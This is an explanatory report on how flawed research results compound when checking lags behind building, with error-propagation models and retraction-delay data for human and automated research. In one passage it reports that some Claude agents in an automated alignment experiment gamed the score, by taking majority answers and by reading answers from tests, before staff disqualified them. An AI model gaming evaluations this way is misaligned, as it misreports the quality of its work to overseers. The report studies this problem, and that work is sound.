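# Checking speed versus building speed: when errors compound in human and automated research

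## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

Researchers routinely build on results that nobody outside the original team has checked. A chemist uses a published measurement, or a programmer imports somebody else's trained model. This is usually harmless, and science would move very slowly without it. But when an unchecked result is wrong, people may keep building on it until someone finds the error. AI systems that run experiments and write papers have made this old worry more pressing, because they may add new results much faster than anyone can check the existing ones.

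Suppose that on day 0 a laboratory posts a finding that a cheap additive doubles the life of a battery (result A). The figure is wrong because someone copied it from an early version of the analysis. The final script, run on the same data, gives a gain of 10%. A second group spends ten days designing a battery pack around the doubled lifetime (result B). A third group then spends ten days using that design to estimate what a fleet of electric buses would cost to run (result C). On day 30 somebody reruns A's final script and sees the smaller number. By then the third group has finished C, and may never have looked at A.

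*Verification latency* is the time from when a result becomes available for use to when someone completes a check capable of exposing its flaw. For A, it is thirty days. If a referee had approved A on day 5 without seeing the script, the latency would still have been thirty days. *Cycle time* is the time one researcher or AI agent takes to produce one result from start to finish, which is ten days for B and ten for C. B *depends* on A because B would fail or change if A were false. A's *descendants* are all the results that depend on it, directly or through other results, so B and C are both descendants of A.

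The *building interval* is the average time between new results that depend directly on a given result. It is easy to confuse with cycle time, which is how long one agent takes to finish a result. Suppose ten agents each finish a result every ten days, and one result in five uses A directly. Together the agents finish one result a day, so A gains a direct dependent every five days. Dividing verification latency by building interval gives the *latency ratio*, here 30/5 = 6, which is the expected number of direct dependents A gains before its check. With n agents, cycle time c, a share f of results that use A directly and verification latency V, the building interval is c/(nf) and the latency ratio is Vnf/c. Adding agents therefore raises the ratio even if no single agent gets faster. The ratio does not count indirect dependents. In the battery story, A had two descendants when its flaw came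 out, but only one was a direct dependent.

Citation counts are a poor measure of dependence. In the survey behind *Status drives how we cite* (2020), authors rated 53.6% of their references as having had at most a minor influence on their research choices. Citations to highly cited papers were about twice as likely to reflect a major influence, and citations to truly famous papers at least three times as likely. So citation counts probably overstate the number of dependents more for obscure papers than for famous ones. Even a major influence is not always dependence, because a paper may inspire a project whose conclusions would hold without it. Citation counts can also miss dependents, since C depends on A but might not cite it.

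### What different checks can expose

The rerun on day 30 caught A's flaw, but it would not have caught every kind of flaw. If a technician had mislabelled the batteries, the same script on the same data would have returned the same wrong figure.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), from the US National Academies, uses *reproduction* to mean rerunning the original code on the original data to check the reported numbers, and *replication* to mean testing the same claim again with new data. Some fields, including parts of computer science, have used the two words the other way round. Reproduction can expose a misreported number or an undocumented step, and it can be quick, but only if the original team has shared its materials. *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, WesternU's account of a large study of the social and behavioural sciences, reports that most results can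 be reproduced when data and code are available, but that most papers still do not share them.

Replication can reveal problems that a rerun would miss, such as a bad sample or a fluke. It takes more work, because somebody has to collect new data, and the result is harder to interpret. The National Academies stress that a failed replication does not by itself show that anything was wrong with the original study. The two studies may have differed in some way that nobody yet understands, and finding out requires further research.

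In peer review, experts read and judge a manuscript, and they can spot a missing control or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence. But they mostly work from the finished text, and Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or identify every assumption behind a conclusion. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that discovering an error is harder than confirming one someone has already pointed out, because discovery means searching the whole solution. If that is right, referees have the harder task, and on long or unfamiliar work peer review will have lower *recall*, the share of real errors that a check finds.

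Proof checking is at the other extreme. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a formally written proof, and it can settle whether a conclusion follows from the statement someone has encoded. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that people must still judge whether the encoded statement is the one mathematicians meant. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes extending the method to other sciences. An AI system would write out the assumptions it needs, a human would approve or reject each one, and Lean would check what follows. A false assumption would still get through if the human approved it.

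Scoring results on a test is often the fastest way to check machine learning research, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows both the power and the limits of this method. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They had to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days.

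Some agents gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another ran code against tests and read off the right answers. Anthropic's staff caught and disqualified these entries. When they tried the best legitimate method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, it produced no statistically significant gain. This was one early trial of one idea, so it is weak evidence about automated research in general, but it does show why a test score can't show whether a method works only on the test.

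### The argument in five premises

1. **Some results are wrong.** For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large team tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Thirteen ways of judging success in the replication study gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. One minus the success rate is not an error rate, for the reason the National Academies give, and because the team chose only positive results, some of which would look weaker on a second try anyway. Still, hardly anyone disputes this premise. How much the error rate matters beside the delay is the subject of "Is the delay in checking the deciding factor?"

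2. **Later work relies on results before anyone has checked them.** Slow checking is not enough to establish this. Celik and Al-Hashimi use "verification debt" for the checking that remains outstanding before anyone can rely on a claim, and they are careful about when the debt begins. An untested idea can sit around harmlessly as long as everyone can see that it is provisional. The liability starts when the idea shapes an experiment or becomes a premise for another claim. The human record, including the delay before journals issue a *retraction* (a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper), comes under "How long do human researchers take to catch a flawed result?"

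3. **Reliance carries the error forward.** Given the definition of dependence, this is close to a tautology. What is open is how often use amounts to dependence, and whether later researchers stumble on the error and remove it. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, think the risk is greatest where work passes from one stage to the next: code runs but implements the wrong algorithm, and then a manuscript reports the output as a finding. "When does an error spread faster than checks remove it?" tests the premise with cumulative knowledge processes, mathematical models in which new units of knowledge attach to old ones and sometimes check them.

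4. **Correction costs more as descendants accumulate.** Each further step makes the original basis harder to reconstruct, according to Celik and Al-Hashimi, and the shape of the dependence matters as well as its size. In a simple chain a correction has one path to follow. In what they call a mesh, where many claims support one another, revising one assumption can reopen several others. They also describe a ring, in which claims repeatedly feed into one another and the circulation can pass for independent support. "How can a research pipeline keep checks ahead of dependence?" looks at ways of containing the cost. One is a *gate*, a rule that nothing may build on a result until it has passed a check. Another is *rollback*, which means withdrawing a flawed result together with everything that depends on it.

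5. **Automation shortens building time more than checking time.** The argument needs the word "more". Suppose verification latency is thirty days and the building interval ten, for a latency ratio of 3. If automation makes both ten times shorter, the ratio is still 3, and a flawed result gathers as many direct dependents as before, only sooner. If building gets ten times faster and checking only twice as fast, the ratio rises to 15. Two questions test this premise, one for each side of the comparison: "How quickly do automated systems build on their own results?" and "Which results can be checked as fast as they are produced?"

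The argument depends mostly on this last premise, and the reasons people give for it are mainly about expertise. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) says that auditing an experimental pipeline for subtle bugs, such as test data leaking into training data, takes the same expertise as building the pipeline. Using an agent then shifts the researcher's labour from producing work to inspecting it, without reducing it much. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about physics, where checking a complex analysis written by an agent can be as hard as writing it, and where some steps are irreversible. Once physicists have "unblinded" an analysis, meaning they have looked at the result they had been hiding from themselves, they can lose months of work to an earlier mistake.

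An obvious reply is that AI can both check and build. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept this but add that more capable models may also produce more interconnected material, or lead researchers into fields where they cannot judge what they are reading. Neither point settles how fast checking is relative to building, which surely differs from field to field.

The conclusion that errors compound is somewhat stronger than the premises justify. Together, the premises support the claim that, by the time somebody finds a flaw, more work will rest on it than in the past. Flawed work will keep growing faster than people can clear it away only if checks also reach the work built on a flaw too slowly, or miss too much when they get there.

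In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If the same underlying model proposes the hypothesis, analyses the data and validates the finding, its blind spots recur at every stage. The flawed finding may then enter the next model's training data. Delay plays little part in this, because an instant check by a system with the same blind spots would miss the error just as a slow one would. Evidence for Jeannot's mechanism is therefore not evidence that speed is the problem.

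### Who describes checking as the bottleneck

By mid-2026 this had become a common view among people who build or survey automated science. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) write: "Producing a candidate discovery is no longer the hard part. Verifying it is." As a cautionary case, they cite an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of newly synthesised compounds. The robots had worked properly, but later analysis showed that many of the compounds were ordered versions of already known disordered materials, and that one had come from the training data. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues worry about what happens once agents at one laboratory begin using another laboratory's results.

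Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also distinguish verification (checking whether a workflow ran correctly) from validation (checking whether its result matches physical reality). They consider validation the harder of the two in the physical sciences, and they think this explains why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation. Verification latency, as defined above, lasts until someone completes whichever of these checks is needed to detect the flaw.

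Kong and colleagues, surveying work up to June 2026, call verification the central unresolved problem for autonomous research systems. They cite one system, FARS, that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. This is not a building interval, since the papers need not have depended on one another. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) report that 83% of the 24 working systems they examined came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. These figures indicate whether a check is possible, but they don't measure how long one takes, which is what matters to the argument about compounding errors.

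### Why it matters for alignment research

Anyone who funds or manages alignment research has to decide how many people should produce results and how many should check them. In a hypothetical group of ten, each producer finishes one result a month and each checker checks two. With eight producers and two checkers, the *backlog* of results waiting for a check grows by four a month, and verification latency grows with it. With six producers and four checkers, the group keeps up. If AI agents multiplied each producer's output by ten and checking speed stayed the same, nine of the ten people would have to check for the group to keep up.

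No group needs to check everything. Celik and Al-Hashimi say that trying to do so would halt research, and they would concentrate on the claims that the next important decision depends on. Still, faster building puts more pressure on checking, and Anthropic drew the same lesson from its nine agents: evaluation, rather than generating ideas, could become the core bottleneck in alignment research. Anthropic had also picked an unusually convenient problem with a single objective score. Much of alignment research has no such score, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that it also lacks safe ways to learn from mistakes.

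Researchers disagree about where the bottleneck is. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, lists easy verification among five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task, but thinks the scarcest resource is the judgement needed to turn a vague concern into a precise question. He recommends that funders stop supporting capacity to implement experiments and invest instead in senior researchers with good taste. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* blames structural barriers and a lack of institutional capacity. It also disputes a forecast that most alignment work will happen within a critical period of six to twelve months. If that forecast were right, a check that took a year would finish after the decisions that depended on it had been made.

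## When does an error spread faster than checks remove it?

Other results build on a flawed result, and further results build on those. By the time somebody checks the original, the number of results that depend on it, directly or indirectly, can be much larger than the latency ratio suggests.

### How large a flawed family grows

The following toy model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Suppose every result gains direct dependents at the same average rate b, which is one divided by the building interval. A flawed result appears at time 0. At time L someone exposes it, and everyone stops using it and everything that descends from it. If the family has F members at some moment, counting the original, it gains new ones at a rate of bF. Its expected size therefore grows like money at compound interest, from 1 at the start to e^(bL) at time L. Leaving out the original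 gives

expected descendants = e^(bL) − 1.

The exponent bL is the latency ratio.

| Latency ratio | Expected direct dependents | Expected descendants of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 147 |

Almost every descendant is a direct dependent at a ratio of 0.1, but only 3 of the 19 are at a ratio of 3. Of the rest, on average, 4.5 are one step further away, 4.5 are two steps further, and about seven are more distant than that.

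Here, the number of descendants per flaw depends only on how fast results gain dependents relative to how fast they are checked. A field where each result gains one direct dependent a year and is checked after three years ends up with 19 descendants per flaw. A group of AI agents where each result gains one direct dependent an hour and is checked after three hours ends up with the same number.

The error rate determines how many flawed families start. If a tenth of results contain a flaw of their own, 1,000 results start 100 families, some of which may overlap. Halving the error rate halves that number, whereas halving the latency ratio from 3 to 1.5 shrinks each family from 19 descendants to about 3.5. *FoE* (2026) applies similar mathematics to mistakes inside a single piece of reasoning by an AI model. Each root error can produce further errors when later steps reuse it, and the expected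 total falls if the model makes fewer root errors or if each error produces others more slowly. In other models the error rate matters more than the delay, and the section "Is the delay in checking the deciding factor?" compares them.

Low recall can greatly increase the number of descendants an error leaves. Suppose each check takes time L and catches the flaw half the time, and that a new, independent check starts whenever one misses. At a latency ratio of 0.5, an error would leave 0.65 descendants on average under a perfect check. With 50% recall it leaves 3.7, nearly six times as many, because the family keeps compounding during each extra round. At a ratio of 1, the expected number is infinite because each further round is half as likely as the one before but makes the family 2.7 times larger.

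A real family is always finite, because N workers with cycle time c can finish at most NL/c results during a wait of length L. In the battery example, ten agents with a ten-day cycle gave a latency ratio of 6, for which the formula yields 402 descendants. But those agents can finish only 30 results in thirty days, and no chain of dependence among those results can be more than three links long.

A fixed workforce also slows the growth well before it reaches the cap, because a constant stream of new results is spread over more and more old ones. Suppose a field holds 100 results and adds 30 during the wait, and each new result relies on one existing result picked at random. A flawed result then gains 0.3 descendants on average. If each new result relies on three existing ones, it gains about 1.2. Sustained exponential growth requires a workforce that grows along with the stock of results.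 Such a workforce is hard to build with people, who take years to train, and easier with AI agents, because anyone with enough computing power can start more copies.

### When checks fall behind

So far L has been a fixed number, but it rises whenever a backlog builds up.

Suppose a group produces 150 results a day and checks 50 a day, in order of arrival. The backlog grows by 100 a day. After 30 days, 3,000 results are waiting, and a result that arrives then will wait 60 days for its check (3,000 divided by 50). A result that arrives on day 60 will wait 120 days. If the building interval is 20 days, the latency ratio rises from nearly zero at the start to 3 on day 30 and 6 on day 60, even though the rates of building and checking stay constant.

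Tripling the number of checkers on day 30 would stop the backlog from growing, but the 3,000 results already in it would remain, and each new result would wait 20 days for a check. To shorten the queue, the group would have to check results faster than it produced them for a while. It could instead keep the original number of checkers and have them always take the newest result first. They would then check a third of the results almost at once and never reach the rest.

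### After the flaw comes out

The formula assumes that exposing a flaw removes the flawed result and everything built on it at once. This is rollback, and it works only if somebody knows which results depend on the flawed one. Otherwise, those results can stay in use after the original is rejected. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026) describes correction as often slow, uneven and incomplete once an idea has settled into research and practice. Its example is the chemist Liebig's weakly supported association between meat, protein and strength, which still shapes what people eat more than a century later.

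Suppose correction passes down the family one link at a time. People re-examine B, the battery pack built around measurement A, only after someone shows that A is wrong, and they re-examine C, the estimate for the buses, only after B is shown to be wrong. Mathematicians call this a *birth-and-assassination process*. Each member of the family can produce offspring as soon as it appears, but the delay before its own removal starts only when its parent is removed. A member five generations down has to wait for five delays in a row, and it can gain dependents the whole time.

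Aldous and Krebs proved the threshold for this process, and Bordenave (2008) restates it in *On the birth-and-assassination process*. If the delays are random and exponentially distributed, the family is certain to die out only when the birth rate times the average delay is at most 1/4. If all delays are equally long, their general condition gives a threshold of 1/e, or about 0.37.

An error is easier to contain if each result that inherits it gets its own check, timed from that result's release and able to expose the inherited flaw. The average number of direct dependents per flawed result then equals the latency ratio, and the error dies out if the ratio is below 1.

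| How correction reaches descendants | Latency ratio at which a flawed family can start to grow without end |
|---|---|
| Rollback of the whole family when the original falls | None: growth always stops at time L |
| A separate check for each descendant, timed from its release | 1 |
| One link at a time, equal delays | About 0.37 |
| One link at a time, exponentially distributed delays | 0.25 |

At a latency ratio of 0.5, some flaws would never disappear under link-by-link correction, even though a result would usually be checked before anyone had built on it. With separate checks, a flaw at that ratio has one descendant on average and then disappears.

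The average number of descendants per flaw can also mislead near the threshold. With random delays and a ratio of 0.24, Bordenave's formulas give an average of 0.67. But the chance that a family exceeds n members shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1.5), so slowly that the variance is infinite. With separate checks at a ratio below 1, the chance of a large family falls exponentially with its size. A laboratory that corrects its work link by link could therefore see hundreds of flaws leave few or no descendants, conclude that its corrections were working, and then find one with thousands.

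### The cumulative knowledge process

Researchers often find an error because they are about to build on the result that contains it. The models so far separate checking from building, but the cumulative knowledge process models this kind of checking. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer, Mossel and Sudan introduced it in 2023, and *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) extended it. The original version adds one unit of knowledge at a time, such as a paper or a piece of software, and each addition goes as follows.

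1. The new unit attaches to one existing unit, its parent. Popular units attract more children: the chance of picking a given parent is proportional to one plus the number of children it has that nobody has exposed as false. A unit that someone has already exposed gets no more children.
2. With probability ε, the new unit contains an error of its own, which nobody can see yet.
3. With probability p, whoever adds the unit runs a check. The checker inspects the new unit, then its parent, then its grandparent, and so on up to k levels, and stops at the first unit that either contains an error of its own or already carries the label "false".
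4. If the checker finds such a unit, every unit on the path from there down to the new one gets the label "false". If the checker finds nothing, all of them stay in use.

In the battery example, suppose another result, D, also depends on A, and a new result, E, builds on C. A check two levels deep covers E, C and B and finds nothing, because none of them contains an error of its own. A check three levels deep reaches A, and E, C, B and A all get the label. D stays in use because the check didn't cover it, and people can keep building on it until a later check traces back through D to A.

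Brandenberger and colleagues assume that nobody cleans up D as well, and they defend this as realistic for a large literature. Someone who finds an error in a paper may tell its authors and those of the few other papers involved, but will probably lack the time and means to contact everyone who relied on it. No central agency contacts them either.

An error is *eliminated* if, at some point, everything that descends from it carries the label. It *survives* if there is some chance that at least one descendant always remains in use. The clearest theorems concern a simple version of the model, which starts with a single error and adds no new ones. The reasoning in every later unit is sound, but each unit is false because it descends from the original error, so the only question is whether that error is eliminated.

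- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, the family is certain to die out.
- If p is at most 1/4, the family survives with positive probability, however deep the checks go.
- If k is 2, the family survives with positive probability for every p below 1.

Nobody has proved what happens when p lies between 1/4 and 6/7 and the checks go deeper than two levels. Depths of 3 and 4 are also open for larger p. An earlier version of the first theorem required a depth of only 4, and Brandenberger and colleagues quoted it in that form before a revision corrected the proof and raised the depth to 5.

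An outcome that occurs "with positive probability" may still not occur. If p is 1/4, whoever adds the first new unit has a one-in-four chance of checking it, finding the error directly above, and ending the process.

The result for two-level checks is perhaps the most surprising, since it holds even if 99% of new units come with a check. Suppose the error has a single child with a large family below it. A two-level check can reach the error only if the new unit attaches at the top, and as the family grows, more new units attach further down. The expected size of the family before a new unit attaches at the top is infinite. By then the family has so many branches that removing the top breaks it into many smaller families, each of which can repeat the process.

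### Where 6/7 and 1/4 come from

The proof of elimination uses a *potential function*, a single number that measures how much trouble the undetected units could still cause. These units form connected clusters. Each unit contributes one plus its number of children, and this sum is doubled for every level the unit is below the top of its cluster. Units far from the top count for more because a check that starts there is less likely to reach the top.

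Call a cluster's potential Φ, and let D be the sum of "one plus the number of children" over its units. Two things can happen when a new unit joins a large cluster:

- Without a successful check, the new unit raises the potential by at most 3Φ/D on average.
- With a successful check, the top unit goes and every remaining unit moves up at least one level, which cuts the potential by at least half. The chance that the new unit lands close enough to the top, and that whoever adds it runs a check, is at least (2k − 3)p/D.

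The expected change is therefore less than

(Φ/D) × [3 − (2k − 3)p/2],

and the potential falls on average if (2k − 3)p is at least 6. At depth 5 this means 7p ≥ 6, which is where 6/7 comes from. At depth 4 it would mean 5p ≥ 6, which is impossible for a probability. In a cluster with fewer than k units every check reaches the top, and a separate calculation gives 6/7 again, so checking deeper than five levels does not lower the requirement. The potential can't go below zero, it falls on average at every step, and it never changes by less than 1. It must therefore reach zero, at which point no undetected unit is left.

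The proof of survival uses a count of clusters and *leaves* (units without children). More than half the time, a new unit attaches to one that already has a child, which adds a leaf. Checks remove leaves and clusters, but the count still rises by more than 1/2 − 2p per step on average, so it keeps growing when p is at most 1/4.

Both numbers come from the methods of proof, and the true dividing line could be anywhere between them. Brandenberger and colleagues conjecture that there is a single sharp threshold, and they ran simulations to estimate where it falls. They also proved, for the simple model with one parent per unit, that checking more often or more deeply never lets an error survive that would otherwise be eliminated. But deeper checks don't always make up for less frequent ones. The error can survive when a quarter of new units check 20 levels deep, and it is eliminated when 6/7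 of them check five levels deep, even though the second policy inspects fewer levels per new unit on average (about 4.3, compared with up to five).

### The same checks, four times the results

Suppose a field produces 100 results a day and its members run 90 checks, each five levels deep. Then p, the share of new results that come with a check, is 90%. This is above 6/7, so in the simple model any error is certain to die out. Now suppose automation raises output to 400 results a day, while the field's members remain as careful as before and still run 90 checks of the same quality. Then p falls to 22.5%, which is below 1/4, so the error can survive indefinitely.

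The guarantee no longer holds above 105 results a day, where p drops below 6/7. From 360 results a day, p is at most 1/4. Between those two rates, there is no proof either way. Restoring the guarantee at 400 results a day would take 343 checks a day.

Deeper checks can limit the size of any one undetected cluster of errors, though they would not eliminate the error at 22.5%. If (2k − 3)p is at least 12, the largest undetected cluster grows no faster than roughly the total number of units raised to the power 0.55, so its share of the whole shrinks towards zero. With p at 1/6, that takes checks 38 levels deep. Few human researchers would trace an argument back through 38 papers. Software that records what each result relies on might manage it, if each level took little effort to check.

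### New errors, several parents and imperfect checks

In the general model, new errors keep arriving, so some are nearly always undetected. Elimination here means that the effects of each error eventually die out. Brandenberger and colleagues show that this is possible for any error probability below 1 if newcomers check often enough and deeply enough. The share of undetected false units then stays small too. For example, if 10% of new units contain an error, 90% of newcomers check, and the checks are deep enough, the expected number of undetected false units is at most about 1.1% of the expected number of true ones.

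The result holds whether newcomers favor units with more children, pick parents uniformly at random, or follow many of the rules in between. It fails if having more children increases a unit's attractiveness too sharply. When attractiveness grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of children, an error can survive checks of any limited depth, as long as some newcomers skip them. This is because newcomers may eventually all build on the same popular unit, and if that unit is far enough below the error, their checks won't reach it.

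Units in the extended model can have several parents. This gives an error more ways to spread, because a unit is false if any of its ancestors contains an error. But it also gives a checker more routes up to the error, and Brandenberger and colleagues prove that shallower checks can then be enough. They conjecture, but have not proved in general, that adding parents never makes errors harder to eliminate.

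Brandenberger and colleagues also allow for sabotage. At each step there is a small probability that an adversary adds the unit, chooses its parents, and decides whether it contains an error. Frequent and deep checks still eliminate every error if adversarial steps are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on how many parents the adversary may choose. In slides for a talk on the work, Brandenberger and colleagues mention AI agents contributing to a shared body of knowledge as one setting where such errors need controlling.

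If a check that reaches an error recognises it with probability d (the check's recall), the elimination theorems hold with p replaced by p × d. If 90% of newcomers check with 80% recall, the product is 72%, which is too low for the simple model's guarantee to apply. Even if everyone checked, recall would have to be at least 6/7, or about 86%. The section "Which results can be checked as fast as they are produced?" reports the recall of AI checkers.

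There is also a minimum that no amount of depth can get around. If p is lower than the error probability ε, errors survive with positive probability. To see why, count the places where undetected falsehood begins: units that contain an error of their own, and units whose parent someone has already exposed. Consider a new unit that joins an error's family. It adds one such place if it contains an error and nobody checks it, which has probability ε(1 − p). A check of a sound newcomer removes at most one, and this has probability p(1 − ε). The difference is ε − p, so if p is smaller than ε the number rises on average. If one new result in five contains an error, at least one newcomer in five must check, and that is only the minimum. (In versions where the checker examines each parent separately, the comparison is between ε and p times the average number of parents.)

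### Time, delay and real dependence

In the cumulative knowledge process, time advances by one step whenever someone adds a unit. Checks happen only at those steps, so more building automatically brings more checking. If automation made everyone ten times faster, including the checkers, p would stay the same and so would the outcome.

This is a fair description of fields where using a result tends to expose its flaws. Suppose each descendant of the battery measurement has a 10% chance of revealing the mistake, perhaps because engineers test the finished pack and it wears out early. On average it takes ten descendants to reveal the mistake, whether they are built in ten years or ten minutes, so building faster does no extra damage per flaw. The description fits poorly in fields where checks need a separate supply of experts or laboratory time that does not grow with output. In the example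 with 400 results a day, p fell only because the number of checks stayed at 90.

The process also treats each check as instantaneous. A newcomer checks and labels the path before anyone else can add a unit, whereas a real replication might take a year, while others keep building. Birth-and-assassination processes include this delay, but they assume that every correction eventually arrives and that no check misses an error. In both kinds of model, the outcome depends on how fast correction is relative to growth, but neither gives a number that applies directly to a real field.

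The assumption most likely to exaggerate the danger is that every descendant of an error is false. If a result picks up three apparent dependents before anyone checks it, but only half of such links are real, the latency ratio is 1.5 rather than 3, and the toy model gives 3.5 descendants instead of 19. The section "How long do human researchers take to catch a flawed result?" covers how often citing papers actually depend on what they cite.

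## How long do human researchers take to catch a flawed result?

Most of the evidence on how long human researchers take to catch flawed results comes from retracted papers. The delay is easiest to measure there because each paper has a publication date and a retraction date. Failed replications provide a second, much smaller set of dates. Both sources include only the flaws that someone found.

### From publication to retraction

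Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles in the Retraction Watch database, a public catalogue of retractions in all fields. The average was 1,045 days, or almost three years. The standard deviation was 1,225 days because a minority of papers took extremely long. Journals retracted a quarter of the papers within 285 days and half within 640 days. The slowest quarter took more than 1,387 days, and one paper took 81 years.

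The median time to retraction is 640 days, but the mean delay is a better guide to how many direct dependents a flawed paper gains, because that number grows in proportion to the delay and the slowest cases contribute most to it. Indirect dependents compound, so even the mean delay underestimates them.

It is hard to say whether some fields retract flawed papers faster than others. Joëts and Mignon compared each field with geography in their main model, which controls for region, type of journal and reason for retraction, and found no significant differences. But geography supplied only about five papers (0.02% of the total), so the comparison could hardly detect any. The reason for retraction made a clearer difference. Papers with data problems took 50.9% longer to be retracted than papers whose notices recorded only a withdrawal, while papers with referencing errors took 16.6% less time.

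Publishers differ enormously. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions recorded between 1997 and early 2026:

| Publisher | Retractions | Median delay (days) | Middle half of delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 | 29–60 |
| ACM | 354 | 189 | 189–189 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 | 378–621 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 | 139–1,368 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 | 264–1,400 |
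| IOS Press | 1,671 | 651 | 386–1,092 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 758 | 266–1,267 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 818 | 422–1,217 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 | 409–1,938 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 | 512–2,865 |

Several of these medians mainly reflect clean-up campaigns. ACM, a computing society, issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, after someone compromised the peer review of two conference proceedings. Hindawi's delays are similar to one another because it retracted thousands of papers at once, many of them from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. IEEE, an engineering society, has a median of only 41 days, but 9,526 of its notices contain little or no explanation, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of flaw it caught. PLoS, at the slow end, retracts mostly over suspect data, duplicated images and unreliable results. Oppenlaender thinks the spread reflects how many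 editors a publisher can spare, how complicated the investigations are, and how much evidence it wants before it acts.

Joëts and Mignon's overall median of 640 days, or 21 months, is close to the median in at least one narrower sample. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports a median of 22 months for 789 papers on microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes.

### Why these averages mislead

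The ten publishers in Oppenlaender's comparison put out 42.6 million works over the period, so they retracted about one in 900. Far more than that are seriously flawed. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) considers it a justified estimate that at least a quarter of the randomised trials behind clinical practice are untrustworthy. Even if that estimate is several times too high, most flawed papers have no retraction date and so are not counted in the average times to retraction.

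Suppose 100 papers are flawed, journals retract ten of them after three years each, and the other ninety are still in use after twenty years. The average delay in the retraction record is three years, but the average flaw across all 100 papers has already lasted more than eighteen years.

Many retractions also have little to do with wrong results. Almost 31% of the notices in Oppenlaender's data mention plagiarism, and a plagiarised paper may report a correct finding. Others concern fraud. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, found a mean delay of 46.8 months for misconduct and 26.0 months for error. Fraud takes longer because people who fabricate data try to hide it, and journals need stronger evidence before they accuse anyone. For a pipeline whose main problem is honest mistakes, 26 months is the closer comparison.

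#### Has retraction become faster?

Steen and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, in May 2012 and found 2,047 retracted articles. Articles from 2002 or earlier took an average of 49.8 months to be retracted, compared with 23.8 months for later ones. Palmer reported at the time, in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*, that Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, called this "very good news".

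The fall could be an illusion. Suppose three flawed papers are published every year, and journals always retract one after a year, one after five years and one after nine, for an average of five. Someone who searches the database at the end of 2012 finds all three papers from 2000 and correctly calculates an average of five years. For 2005, the search finds only the papers retracted after one and five years, because the third won't be retracted until 2014, so the average is three. For 2010, it finds only the paper retracted after one year, so the average is one. Retraction seems to have become five times faster, even though the delays are the same for every year's papers.

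Statisticians call this *truncation*. In the real data, a paper from January 1990 could show a delay of up to 22 years, but a paper from January 2010 could show at most 28 months. Steen and colleagues warned about the problem and tried to estimate its size. Journals had so far retracted 151 papers from 2010, and the model predicted that the total would eventually reach 221, with the other 70 all retracted after long delays.

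Sorting the same papers by year of retraction reverses the trend, with a mean delay of 29.6 months for retractions up to 2002 and 33.8 months for later ones. This ordering is also biased, because it limits how long a delay early retractions can show. The oldest retracted article in the database dates from 1973, so a retraction in 1980 could not show a delay of much more than seven years. Neither ordering establishes that journals got faster or slower.

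Joëts and Mignon's data have the same weakness. They found that the delay shrank by 7% with each later year of publication, which would halve it in about ten years. They used survival analysis, which can account for papers that have not yet been retracted, but their sample contains none because every paper in it had been retracted by 2023. Their overall mean works out at 34 months, compared with 33 months in Steen and colleagues' sample a decade earlier. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different fields, but it shows no sign of a large improvement.

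#### When people know before the notice

Leaving out uncaught and recent cases makes human checking look faster than it is. *Verification latency* ends when someone completes a check that exposes the flaw, but a slow journal may not retract the paper until years later, which makes checking look slower.

The case of the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii is an extreme example. Other researchers raised concerns about his data in 2000, but there was no public finding of fraud until 2012. That finding led to a recommendation to retract 183 trials. *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry*, which recounts the case, also reports that investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity took 20 months on average between 2001 and 2010, and that some lasted at least nine years.

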